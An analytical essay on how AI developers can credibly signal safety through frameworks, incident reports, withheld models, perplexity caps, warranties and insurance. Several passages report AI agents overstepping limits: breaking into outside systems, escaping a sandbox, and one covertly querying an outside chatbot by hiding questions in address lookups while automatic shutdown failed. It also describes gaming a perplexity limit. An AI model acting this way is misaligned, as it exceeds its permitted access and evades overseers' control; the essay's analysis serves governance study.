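A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing one is easy, but if the developer breaks it, staff may resign, customers may lose trust and regulators may step in. Careless developers should expect to break their promises sooner, so this tied-hands cost should fall more heavily on them, as a useful signal requires. This works only if outsiders notice the breach and care about it, and if the developer can't rewrite the promise first.

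Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), the company had previously paused development of potentially dangerous models, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Outsiders can learn less about the company from the new promise, because it no longer applies when pausing would lose the most business, which is when customers can switch to a rival. The change can reasonably be defended, because if a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses loses customers without making anyone much safer.

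*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two reasons why promises between states may fail, and both apply to companies. First, the stakes can grow. If breaking a promise would cost a developer $50 million, that penalty deters it when it could gain $30 million by breaking the promise, but not when it could gain $500 million two years later. The penalty would have to grow with the developer's revenue, and the embarrassment of breaking a promise probably doesn't grow that way. Second, the sender's aims can change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things.

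Around the time it rewrote its policy, Anthropic kept another promise by refusing to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then stopped using Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which credits Axios. OpenAI announced its own deal with the military hours later. Anthropic's investors bore the financial loss, which was public. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep some limits on how customers use its models, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if one of its own models turned out to be dangerous.

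### Public-benefit companies

Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are both public-benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Adopting this legal form costs very little, so a careless developer can do it as easily as a careful one. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak, because only shareholders, not the public, can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. A company can also drop the status. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported.

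Giving up control is a greater sacrifice for a developer. Anthropic created a trust with the power to elect most of its board, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its commercial company. In principle, people with no share in the profits could then stop a launch. OpenAI's earlier non-profit board used a similar power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Legal control over a company is less effective if employees and investors can ruin the company in response to its use.

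### Incident reports

A developer that publishes reports of its own accidents damages its reputation. Honest reporting should harm a careless developer's reputation more, because it has more accidents to report. But a developer can also leave accidents unreported or fail to look for them.

Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year and its monitoring catches 9 of them, while a careless one has 40 and catches 4. If both publish everything they find, the careful developer looks more than twice as bad. Outsiders who compare the counts will conclude that the careless developer is safer, unless they also know how thoroughly each developer monitors for incidents.

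Anthropic published a report on 30 July 2026 about three cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. As MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) recounts, the company at first described these as closer to operational failures, meaning faults in how it had run the test. A month later, when the number of incidents had risen to four, it revised its diagnosis and identified two alignment failures, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. A company that only wanted to look good would probably not have revised its first explanation. But outsiders who relied on the July report were falsely reassured for a month, and they depended on Anthropic to correct the explanation.

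OpenAI had found about 24 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents by mid-September and had notified dozens of outside parties, according to 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, an article in the Beijing News. One agent had entered a system connected to Australia's public health insurance in June. OpenAI told the Australian government only in September, and the prime minister called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable. A victim outside the company can confirm that an accident happened. A report published before the victim finds out is better evidence of openness than one published afterwards, when the developer may have little left to hide. Victims also bear costs, such as investigating the intrusion and repairing their systems.

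### Withheld models and halted training

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, explains that the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers built models with the same abilities.

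The sales Anthropic lost while it withheld its model from general release are a sunk cost. A careless developer with an equally capable model would have lost about the same amount by withholding it. A developer with a much weaker model could have claimed to be withholding something dangerous and lost nothing. Anthropic would have found it difficult to bluff in this way because its partners could try the model themselves.

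The decision came about six weeks after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. It was consistent with the new policy, because Anthropic believed that other developers did not yet have comparable models, but someone who had read only the policy might not have expected it. Outsiders still don't know what Anthropic would have done if a rival had released a comparable model first.

OpenAI has halted training twice. In July 2026 it disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. Harrison Dupré (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing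 the development and release of models.

The second halt followed an incident on 20 September. As 罗 describes it, an agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post without using the live internet. It found a way to consult an outside chatbot by hiding questions inside requests to the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work as planned, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. On 26 September OpenAI announced that it was suspending training and testing of its latest models.

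A halt like this is hard to interpret. It shows that the company will stop when something goes wrong, but also that something did go wrong, and a more careful developer might not have needed to stop. The cost of the halt is also uncertain. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier OpenAI was already so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Suppose a delay costs a developer $100 million in lost progress, but the chips it frees can earn $40 million from customers who would otherwise have had to wait. The delay then costs that developer only $60 million, while one with spare chips would lose the full $100 million. No public evidence shows that OpenAI used its chips this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out, so they cannot tell how much of the decision was about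 safety.

### A proposal to limit capabilities

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to the summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

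The proposal does not yet tie OpenAI's hands, because it has no limit or penalty. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores on the measure that it wants developers to use, and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. This is a sunk cost, since OpenAI cannot take the information back. Altman also presented the discussion as a way to further the White House accord of September 2026, in which developers had agreed to set safety standards.

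The measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

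Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward it for good answers. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely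 to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's other objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model built without the letter Z. Suppose a model's loss is 1.8, and its developer removes certain tokens from the training text so that the model gives them a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten. If those tokens make up 1% of the test text, the loss rises by about 0.115 and the perplexity rises from about 6.0 to 6.8, though the model is just as useful for nearly everything. An outsider would have to examine how the developer trained the model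 to detect this, because running the test would only confirm that the model predicts the text less well.

If Kaplan is right, a careless developer would give up very little by staying below the limit, so compliance would not distinguish it from a careful one. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game perplexity, but think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a number. They support the proposal but prefer other ways to slow AI development.

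Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit could slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity improved 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behave similarly, even a limit that every developer obeyed would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate will apply exactly, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

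Kaplan proposes instead to track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game but also harder for competitors to agree on. Kaplan works for one of the competitors, and a company may well prefer measures that suit its own methods. OpenAI has published its own loss figures, but the ability scores in the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 come from Anthropic's internal measure.

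### Caution as marketing

A company that announces its model is too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful the model is. Suppose withholding a model costs $40 million in sales but brings $50 million worth of publicity. Any developer, careful or not, would then profit from withholding it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Outsiders should subtract the value of the publicity from the lost sales before deciding what withholding a model proves.

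This suspicion is less convincing for incident reports. 罗 concludes that the accidents behind the 2026 warnings were real and that the warnings were not a performance. Admitting that its agents broke into other organisations' systems is also a poor way for a developer to attract business customers, who will worry about the security of their own systems.

### Warnings that slow rivals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the world to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Luo (罗) points out that the companies asking everyone to slow down were already ahead. They would keep their lead if all developers stopped where they are.

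*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two competing developers. Each has a private system that warns of danger, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both may require too much evidence before acting because they fear falling behind, so that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. If one developer shares only its most alarming evidence, the other learns to discount it. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

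Developers can answer the suspicion by stopping first, as OpenAI did in September, or by showing rivals the evidence. Stopping first puts a developer at a disadvantage if nobody follows. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, notes that sharing the information needed to show that AI development is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He suggests in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that companies could share information step by step as trust grows, or that regulators could require all of them to disclose it, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by going first.

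### Regulators and investors

The same action can mean different things to different audiences. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not offer its shares to the public in 2026 because it still had a lot of safety work to do. Regulators may have found this reassuring. Investors who had hoped to sell their shares had to wait, and some may have wondered whether something was wrong with the models.

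That conflict can make a signal more credible. If investors rewarded delays, careless developers would delay too. A regulator learns more from a delay that investors dislike, at least if careless developers are less willing to upset investors. The developer will be tempted to tell regulators that the delay is a great sacrifice and investors that it hardly matters, but it cannot easily do so in public, where each audience can read both statements.

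Investors may also approve of a delay if they think an accident would cost the company more, but then the delay is weak evidence that the company cares about risks that fall mainly on other people. Different parts of a government may want different things. Anthropic lost the Defense Department as a customer because of limits on military use that might have reassured a safety regulator.

### The legal risk of joint restraint

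A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, while developers that slow down together each lose less but may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

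The companies have to pay for their defence whether or not they win, and successful plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. Public support for a slowdown is therefore a costly signal. But it does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because the legal risk depends on what a company's leaders said about slowing down, not on how safe its models are. Careless developers can avoid the risk by saying nothing, and careful ones may do the same on legal advice.

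The subscribers' complaint also has merit. If developers agree to hold back better models, customers wait longer for them and may pay more for the ones they have. The gain in safety may justify this, but customers did not agree to it. And if every developer stops at the same limit, outsiders can no longer tell which ones would have stopped alone.

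## Warranties, liability and insurance as tests of a developer

A promise to pay when a model fails costs careless developers more than careful ones, because careless developers should expect more failures. Warranties, legal liability and insurance are therefore more promising as proof of safety than a large budget or a delayed launch, which may cost careful and careless developers the same. But they work as proof only if the developer could and would pay.

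### A warranty only the careful developer would offer

Suppose a hospital buys a model for a year from either a careful developer or a careless one. The chance of a serious failure is 1% with the careful developer's model and 5% with the careless developer's, and a failure would cost the hospital $10 million. A developer that promises to cover the whole loss can charge $300,000 more.

The careful developer expects to pay out 1% of $10 million, or $0.1 million, so it gains $0.2 million by offering the warranty. The careless developer expects to pay out $0.5 million, so it would lose $0.2 million. Only the careful developer offers the warranty, so the hospital can tell the two apart. Any premium between $0.1 million and $0.5 million would have the same effect.

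A warranty is less wasteful than the signal in the earlier example, on which a careful developer spent $50 million and which had no other use. Warranty payments go to a hospital that has suffered a loss, and the premium more than covers what the careful developer expects to pay. The warranty doesn't have to cover the whole loss. At a premium of $0.3 million, a promised payment of more than $6 million is enough to deter the careless developer.

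A warranty also gives the developer a reason to stay careful after the sale. For example, cutting its monitoring might save the developer $0.2 million but raise the chance of failure from 1% to 5%. Its expected warranty payments would then rise by $0.4 million, so it would keep monitoring. Money already spent on safety would not give it this incentive.

### Promises beyond a developer's means

If neither developer could pay more than $2 million, the careful developer's expected payment would fall to $20,000 and the careless developer's to $100,000. At a premium of $300,000, the careful developer would gain $280,000 from the warranty and the careless one $200,000. Both would offer it, so buyers could not use it to tell them apart. The careful developer would also have a reason to become careless, because cutting the monitoring would now save $200,000 and add only $80,000 to expected payments.

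The careful developer could still distinguish itself by charging less for the warranty. At a premium of $90,000, it would gain $70,000, while a careless developer would lose $10,000. But the careful developer would give up most of its profit on the warranty, and the hospital would have to realise that a lower premium was better evidence of carefulness.

A limit of $2 million can be realistic for an AI company because one model can serve many hospitals. A developer with $200 million could pay a single $10 million claim, but if it had sold the warranty to 100 hospitals and one flaw harmed them all, it could pay each only $2 million.

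### The insurer's menu

The warranty is a signal if the developer offers it unasked. The hospital is screening by self-selection if it moves first and offers $1 million for the model without a warranty or $1.3 million with one. The careful developer then chooses to sell with the warranty, and the careless one sells without it. A hospital that demands a warranty from every supplier learns less, because a careless developer with a large enough profit margin will also sign.

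When developers buy insurance, the careless ones want the most cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz modelled this problem for markets where customers know their own risk, insurers do not, and competition makes each policy break even. In their model, insurers offer full cover at a high rate, which high-risk customers take, and partial cover at a low rate, which low-risk customers accept.

Suppose each developer has $20 million and could lose $10 million of it. Full cover for the careless developer costs $0.5 million, its expected loss. If insurers also sold full cover for $0.1 million, the careful developer's expected loss, the careless developer would buy that policy and its insurer would lose $0.4 million on average. Insurers therefore have to limit how much the cheaper policy covers, so that the careless developer won't choose it.

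How far insurers must limit the cheap policy's cover depends on how much developers dislike risk. If halving a developer's wealth hurts it as much as doubling its wealth would help, the cheap policy can cover only about $2.3 million of the $10 million loss, for a premium of about $23,000. Full cover at the careful developer's own fair rate would be worth about $38,000 a year to it beyond the premium, but the partial cover is worth only about $18,000 beyond the premium.

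The careless developer gains nothing from this. It pays $0.5 million for full cover, just as it would if no careful developers existed. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk customers admitted that they were high-risk, insurers could offer everyone full cover at a price that matched their risk, and nobody would be worse off.

Insurers cannot avoid the problem by selling everyone the same policy. If half of developers are careless, the average chance of failure is 3%, so an insurer might sell full cover to everyone for $0.3 million. A rival could then offer somewhat less cover at a much lower rate. The careful developers would switch, which Riley likens to skimming the cream, and the first insurer would lose money on the careless ones who stayed.

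The two-policy menu can also fail. If careless developers are rare, an insurer can design a single policy that both types prefer to the menu, because the careful ones pay only slightly more to subsidise the few careless ones. With the numbers above, this is possible when fewer than about 6% of developers are careless. But a rival can then attract the careful developers away from that single policy, so no set of policies lasts and the market has no equilibrium.

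Rothschild and Stiglitz found that insurers cannot sustain separate policies for high-risk and low-risk customers when high-risk customers are few, when the two groups' risks are similar, or when low-risk customers greatly dislike going without full cover. This problem never arises if customers are indifferent to risk. Separate policies for AI developers may therefore be hardest to sustain when most developers are careful.

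The menu also works only if insurers know what other cover a customer has. A careless developer that secretly bought four of the cheap policies would have over $9 million of cover at the careful developer's rate. Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that each customer could buy only one policy, though they called the assumption objectionable. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later modelled insurers and customers who choose what to disclose, and found that an equilibrium always exists. With two types of customer, both buy a shared policy priced at the average risk, and high-risk customers secretly top it up to full cover at their own rate. Low-risk customers still lose out, now because they pay more for the shared policy than their own risk warrants.

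A developer with little insurance is not necessarily careful. It may be rich enough to absorb its own losses, or insurers may have refused to sell it more.

### Changing who moves first

Under Stiglitz and Weiss's conditions, letting outsiders move first can narrow the range of possible outcomes but not widen it. The earlier example of safety spending shows why. A unit of signal cost a careful developer $1 million and a careless one $2 million, and any required level from 50 to 100 units could separate them. If outsiders expected 90 units, they could assume that a developer that stopped at 50 was careless, so careful developers had to spend $90 million.

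If outsiders move first, one of them can offer to trust any developer that spends $50 million on the signal. Careful developers will prefer this to an offer that requires $90 million, and careless developers still have nothing to gain by accepting. Competition between outsiders therefore removes the higher requirements. When a developer moves first, outsiders can assume that it is careless if it does something they didn't expect. They don't have to make this judgement if they move first, because each developer takes the best terms on offer.

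Screening by self-selection can spare the careful developer the extra $40 million, but the developer must still pay the $50 million needed to make imitation unprofitable. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market, the careful party gives up full cover instead. If more than half of developers are careful, even this outcome is uncertain, because an outsider could do better by offering to value every developer at the average, just as an insurer could by offering everyone a single policy.

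Stiglitz and Weiss's result may fail if there are gaps in the available actions or if costs don't differ regularly enough between types of customer. A company might then keep selling a loss-making policy because it draws some customers away from a profitable one, so one type of customer would subsidise another.

Stiglitz and Weiss also warned that models like theirs leave out history, although people rely heavily on experience to judge what others will do. Insurers of AI have little experience to draw on.

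### What developers promise their customers

By January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to defend business customers against claims that their models' output infringed copyright. These promises, called indemnities, came with conditions. Microsoft's applied only to customers who used the content filters built into its products.

A copyright indemnity costs more for a developer that was careless about where its training data came from. It provides little evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Because all four companies offer one, it no longer distinguishes them even on copyright.

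Standard contracts limit what the developer owes for most other losses. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, a hospital that paid $200,000 a year could recover at most $200,000 of its $10 million loss. The careful developer would expect to pay $2,000 and the careless one $10,000, so either could afford to make the promise.

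Anthropic revealed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement shows that legal claims can cost a frontier developer a lot of its own money, at least when the victims are organised and can identify their losses.

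An uncapped indemnity is better evidence than one limited to a year's fees. But it covers only the claims named in the contract, and the developer can pay only as much as its assets allow.

### What insurers exclude

A business that uses AI may already have some insurance against AI failures. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither mentions a risk nor excludes it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that a policy for cyber or property losses might pay if a logistics platform's failure disrupted a supply chain. Insurers have begun to remove this cover.

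Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for insurance agents, describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that Verisk introduced in January 2026. Verisk's ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Verisk defines generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The insurer Berkley has written its own, even broader exclusion.

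| Exclusion | Type of insurance | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
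| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures businesses against AI losses, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO wording immediately. Testudo stands to gain customers if that happens. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, still didn't know in July how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption, but thought that some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for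 AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Other insurers are adding cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that their policies cover AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, although many AI risks are still spread across several older kinds of policy.

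Testudo's policy insures businesses that use other companies' AI models. It covers them if the AI gives a third party bad advice, injures someone, damages property, infringes intellectual property or reveals protected information. Testudo did not plan at first to insure companies that develop AI, sell it as a service or customise a model for a particular use. According to Big “I”, developers could already get cover through insurance for technology companies' errors.

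That cover is shrinking too. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes some insurers that decline to cover what AI systems produce and others that cover only listed AI risks. Companies that cannot buy enough insurance may set up their own insurer, known as a captive. This can help them put money aside, but it does not give outsiders an independent opinion of their risk.

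### What outsiders can learn from insurance

An insurer that excludes AI from every policy isn't screening, because it treats careful and careless developers alike. A refusal says something about how hard the risk is to price, but nothing about which developer is safer. To screen, an insurer would have to offer a choice of policies or investigate each customer. Testudo promised not to carry out long, invasive audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but gives outsiders less reason to treat it as a certificate of safety. (An insurer could also pay an independent auditor to investigate.)

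Insurers also lack data on the failures that matter most. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI claims understate the true losses, because many losses appear as ordinary cyber, directors' or liability claims. More data is coming, as AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. But the study's categories are patents, copyright, and personal claims such as privacy violations, so insurers could learn almost nothing from these cases about the chance that a model will help start an epidemic.

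Insurance can make a warranty less informative. Suppose a quarter of developers are careless, and an insurer that cannot tell them from careful ones charges $0.2 million to cover any $10 million warranty. Suppose also that buyers pay $0.3 million extra for a model with the warranty. A careless developer, which expects $0.5 million in claims, would lose $0.2 million by offering the warranty uninsured but can make $0.1 million with insurance. Careful developers expect only $0.1 million in claims, so many will not buy the insurance. The insurer will then have mostly careless customers, and will lose an average of $0.3 million on each careless one.

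If the insurer makes developers pay a third of every claim, a careless developer that offers the warranty just breaks even. If the share is any larger, the careless developer loses money, so buyers can again treat a warranty as evidence that a developer is careful. Sharing losses also preserves some of the developer's incentive to be careful.

Governments could push insurers to distinguish between developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that governments quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude AI, and require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit AI cover. An insurer asked for that cover would have to price each developer's risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four other policies to build up the market. Allen's main concern is that businesses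 will adopt AI more slowly without insurance. An insurance market could solve that problem without revealing much about safety, for example if governments subsidised cover for every developer.

### Rare catastrophes

Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks that insurers can spread across many customers, which excludes risks such as nuclear war, floods and plagues. An AI catastrophe could be similar, because one flaw in a popular model could harm all its users at once.

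Anthropic warned in its share filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that its current insurance might not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The warning suggests that investors and the public shouldn't count on insurers to pay for a catastrophe. It doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks one is, because companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

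The developer's own assets would not cover a large enough accident either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which would cover almost any ordinary lawsuit. But suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for a careful developer and 5 in 10,000 for a careless one. The expected damage is $100 million a year for the careful developer and $500 million for the careless one. If neither could pay more than $131 billion, they would expect to pay only about $13 million and $66 million a year.

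This weakens the incentive to be careful. If the careless developer could match the careful developer's level of safety for $100 million a year, doing so would prevent $400 million of expected damage but save the developer only about $52 million, so the savings alone would not justify the investment.

The cash figure is only a rough guide to what a developer could lose. If an accident ruined the company, its owners would also lose their future profits. But victims might have to share the money with suppliers, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody could collect on a warranty. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

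### Harm to people outside the contract

A warranty protects the customer who buys it, not other people whom a failure may harm. It may still show that the developer is careful if the failures that hurt customers come from the same flaws as those that hurt everyone else, but often they won't. For example, a model that is very reliable at reading X-rays can also be very helpful to someone planning a cyberattack.

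Victims who have no contract with the developer must rely on the courts, or on penalties set by law. Courts can hold a careless developer liable whether or not it promised to pay, so being liable doesn't make a developer look careful. But liability gives every developer a reason to avoid harm, up to the limit of what it can pay. A developer could signal that it is careful by accepting more liability than the law requires.

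Victims may also sue the business that used the model. If an accounting firm's chatbot gives advice that injures someone, a policy with the new ISO CG 40 47 exclusion won't cover the claim. If the firm cannot pay either, the victim bears the loss, although neither the victim nor the developer had any say in the policy. Businesses that lose this coverage may ask developers for stronger indemnities, which would give careful developers more opportunities to show that they are careful.

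### Proving what went wrong

A developer pays only if someone can show that its model caused the loss. The warranty example assumed that the careless developer would pay for every failure, at an expected cost of $0.5 million. If customers can prove only half of their claims, that cost falls to $0.25 million, and the careless developer will also offer the warranty for a premium of $0.3 million. The warranty distinguishes the two developers only if more than 60% of valid claims against the careless one succeed.

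Careful developers may also keep better records, which make it easier for customers to prove claims against them. If customers can prove 90% of failures by the careful developer but only 15% of those by the careless one, the warranty costs the careful developer more, an expected $90,000 compared with $75,000. The warranty would be a better signal if customers could also see what records each developer keeps.

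Insurance adds a second dispute, over which policy should pay. Fenwick explains that this usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology. If a hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly, their claim may fall under employment insurance, while a complaint about a fault in the same software may fall under insurance for technology errors. Each policy may have its own AI exclusion, so a company with several policies may still not be covered for its loss.

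A developer can avoid arguments about causes by promising to pay based on something easier to measure. For example, it could agree to pay $1 million whenever its model's error rate on an agreed test rises above 2%. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Such guarantees suit frequent errors, which a customer can count, but not a catastrophe that nobody has seen before, because no test result would reliably trigger the payment in time.

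### When the customer misuses the model

Developers have good reason not to pay for all the damage their customers cause. A hospital with full cover might stop checking the model's advice, and a criminal could buy a warranty and then cause the damage it covers. In one set of its terms, Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and requires them to report promptly if they think an account has been compromised.

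But preventing misuse is one of the main things a careful developer does. Suppose misuse that better safeguards would have blocked accounts for four of the careless developer's five percentage points of risk, and none of the careful developer's. A warranty that excludes misuse then leaves each developer with a 1% chance of paying. Each expects to pay $0.1 million, so both will offer the warranty for $0.3 million, and the hospital cannot tell from the warranty which has the better safeguards.

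A narrower exclusion would preserve more of the difference. The developer could refuse to pay when a customer deliberately disabled a safeguard, but pay when an ordinary user got past one with a simple trick. Customers and developers would then argue about which tricks were simple, and a developer that kept the only records would have an advantage.

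## What customers and investors can find out for themselves

A hospital that doubts a developer's warranty can test the model before buying it. This is screening by inspection, and it can reveal problems the developer doesn't know about as well as ones the developer hides. How much a buyer learns depends on its budget, expertise and what the developer lets it see.

### What a large customer can do

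Large customers often start with a questionnaire about who can read their data, how the supplier tests new versions and whether it has had security breaches. Many American universities use the same one, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, which has included questions about AI since 2025. The answers are worth little unless the customer can check them or sue over false ones.

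A trial deployment gives better evidence. In the last three months of 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If each of them used it ten times a day for 60 working days, they would use it 12 million times, and a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would occur about 120 times. But the government would learn of a failure only if someone recognised and reported it, and a survey about time saved won't pick up many of them.

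Some customers can test a model against their own records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) used records from the University of Michigan's hospital to test a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. The team didn't need to see inside the model because the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis, whereas no customer has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

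A customer can also hire people to try to make the model misbehave, but may need the developer's permission. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid users from bypassing its safety measures.

A customer can write rights to information into the contract, such as prompt notice of accidents and advance notice of new versions. Template contract clauses for European public buyers of AI include a right to audit the supplier. These rights help protect the customer if the developer becomes less careful after the sale, which testing before purchase cannot do. A government or a large bank can insist on them, but a small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

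### What a test costs and what it is worth

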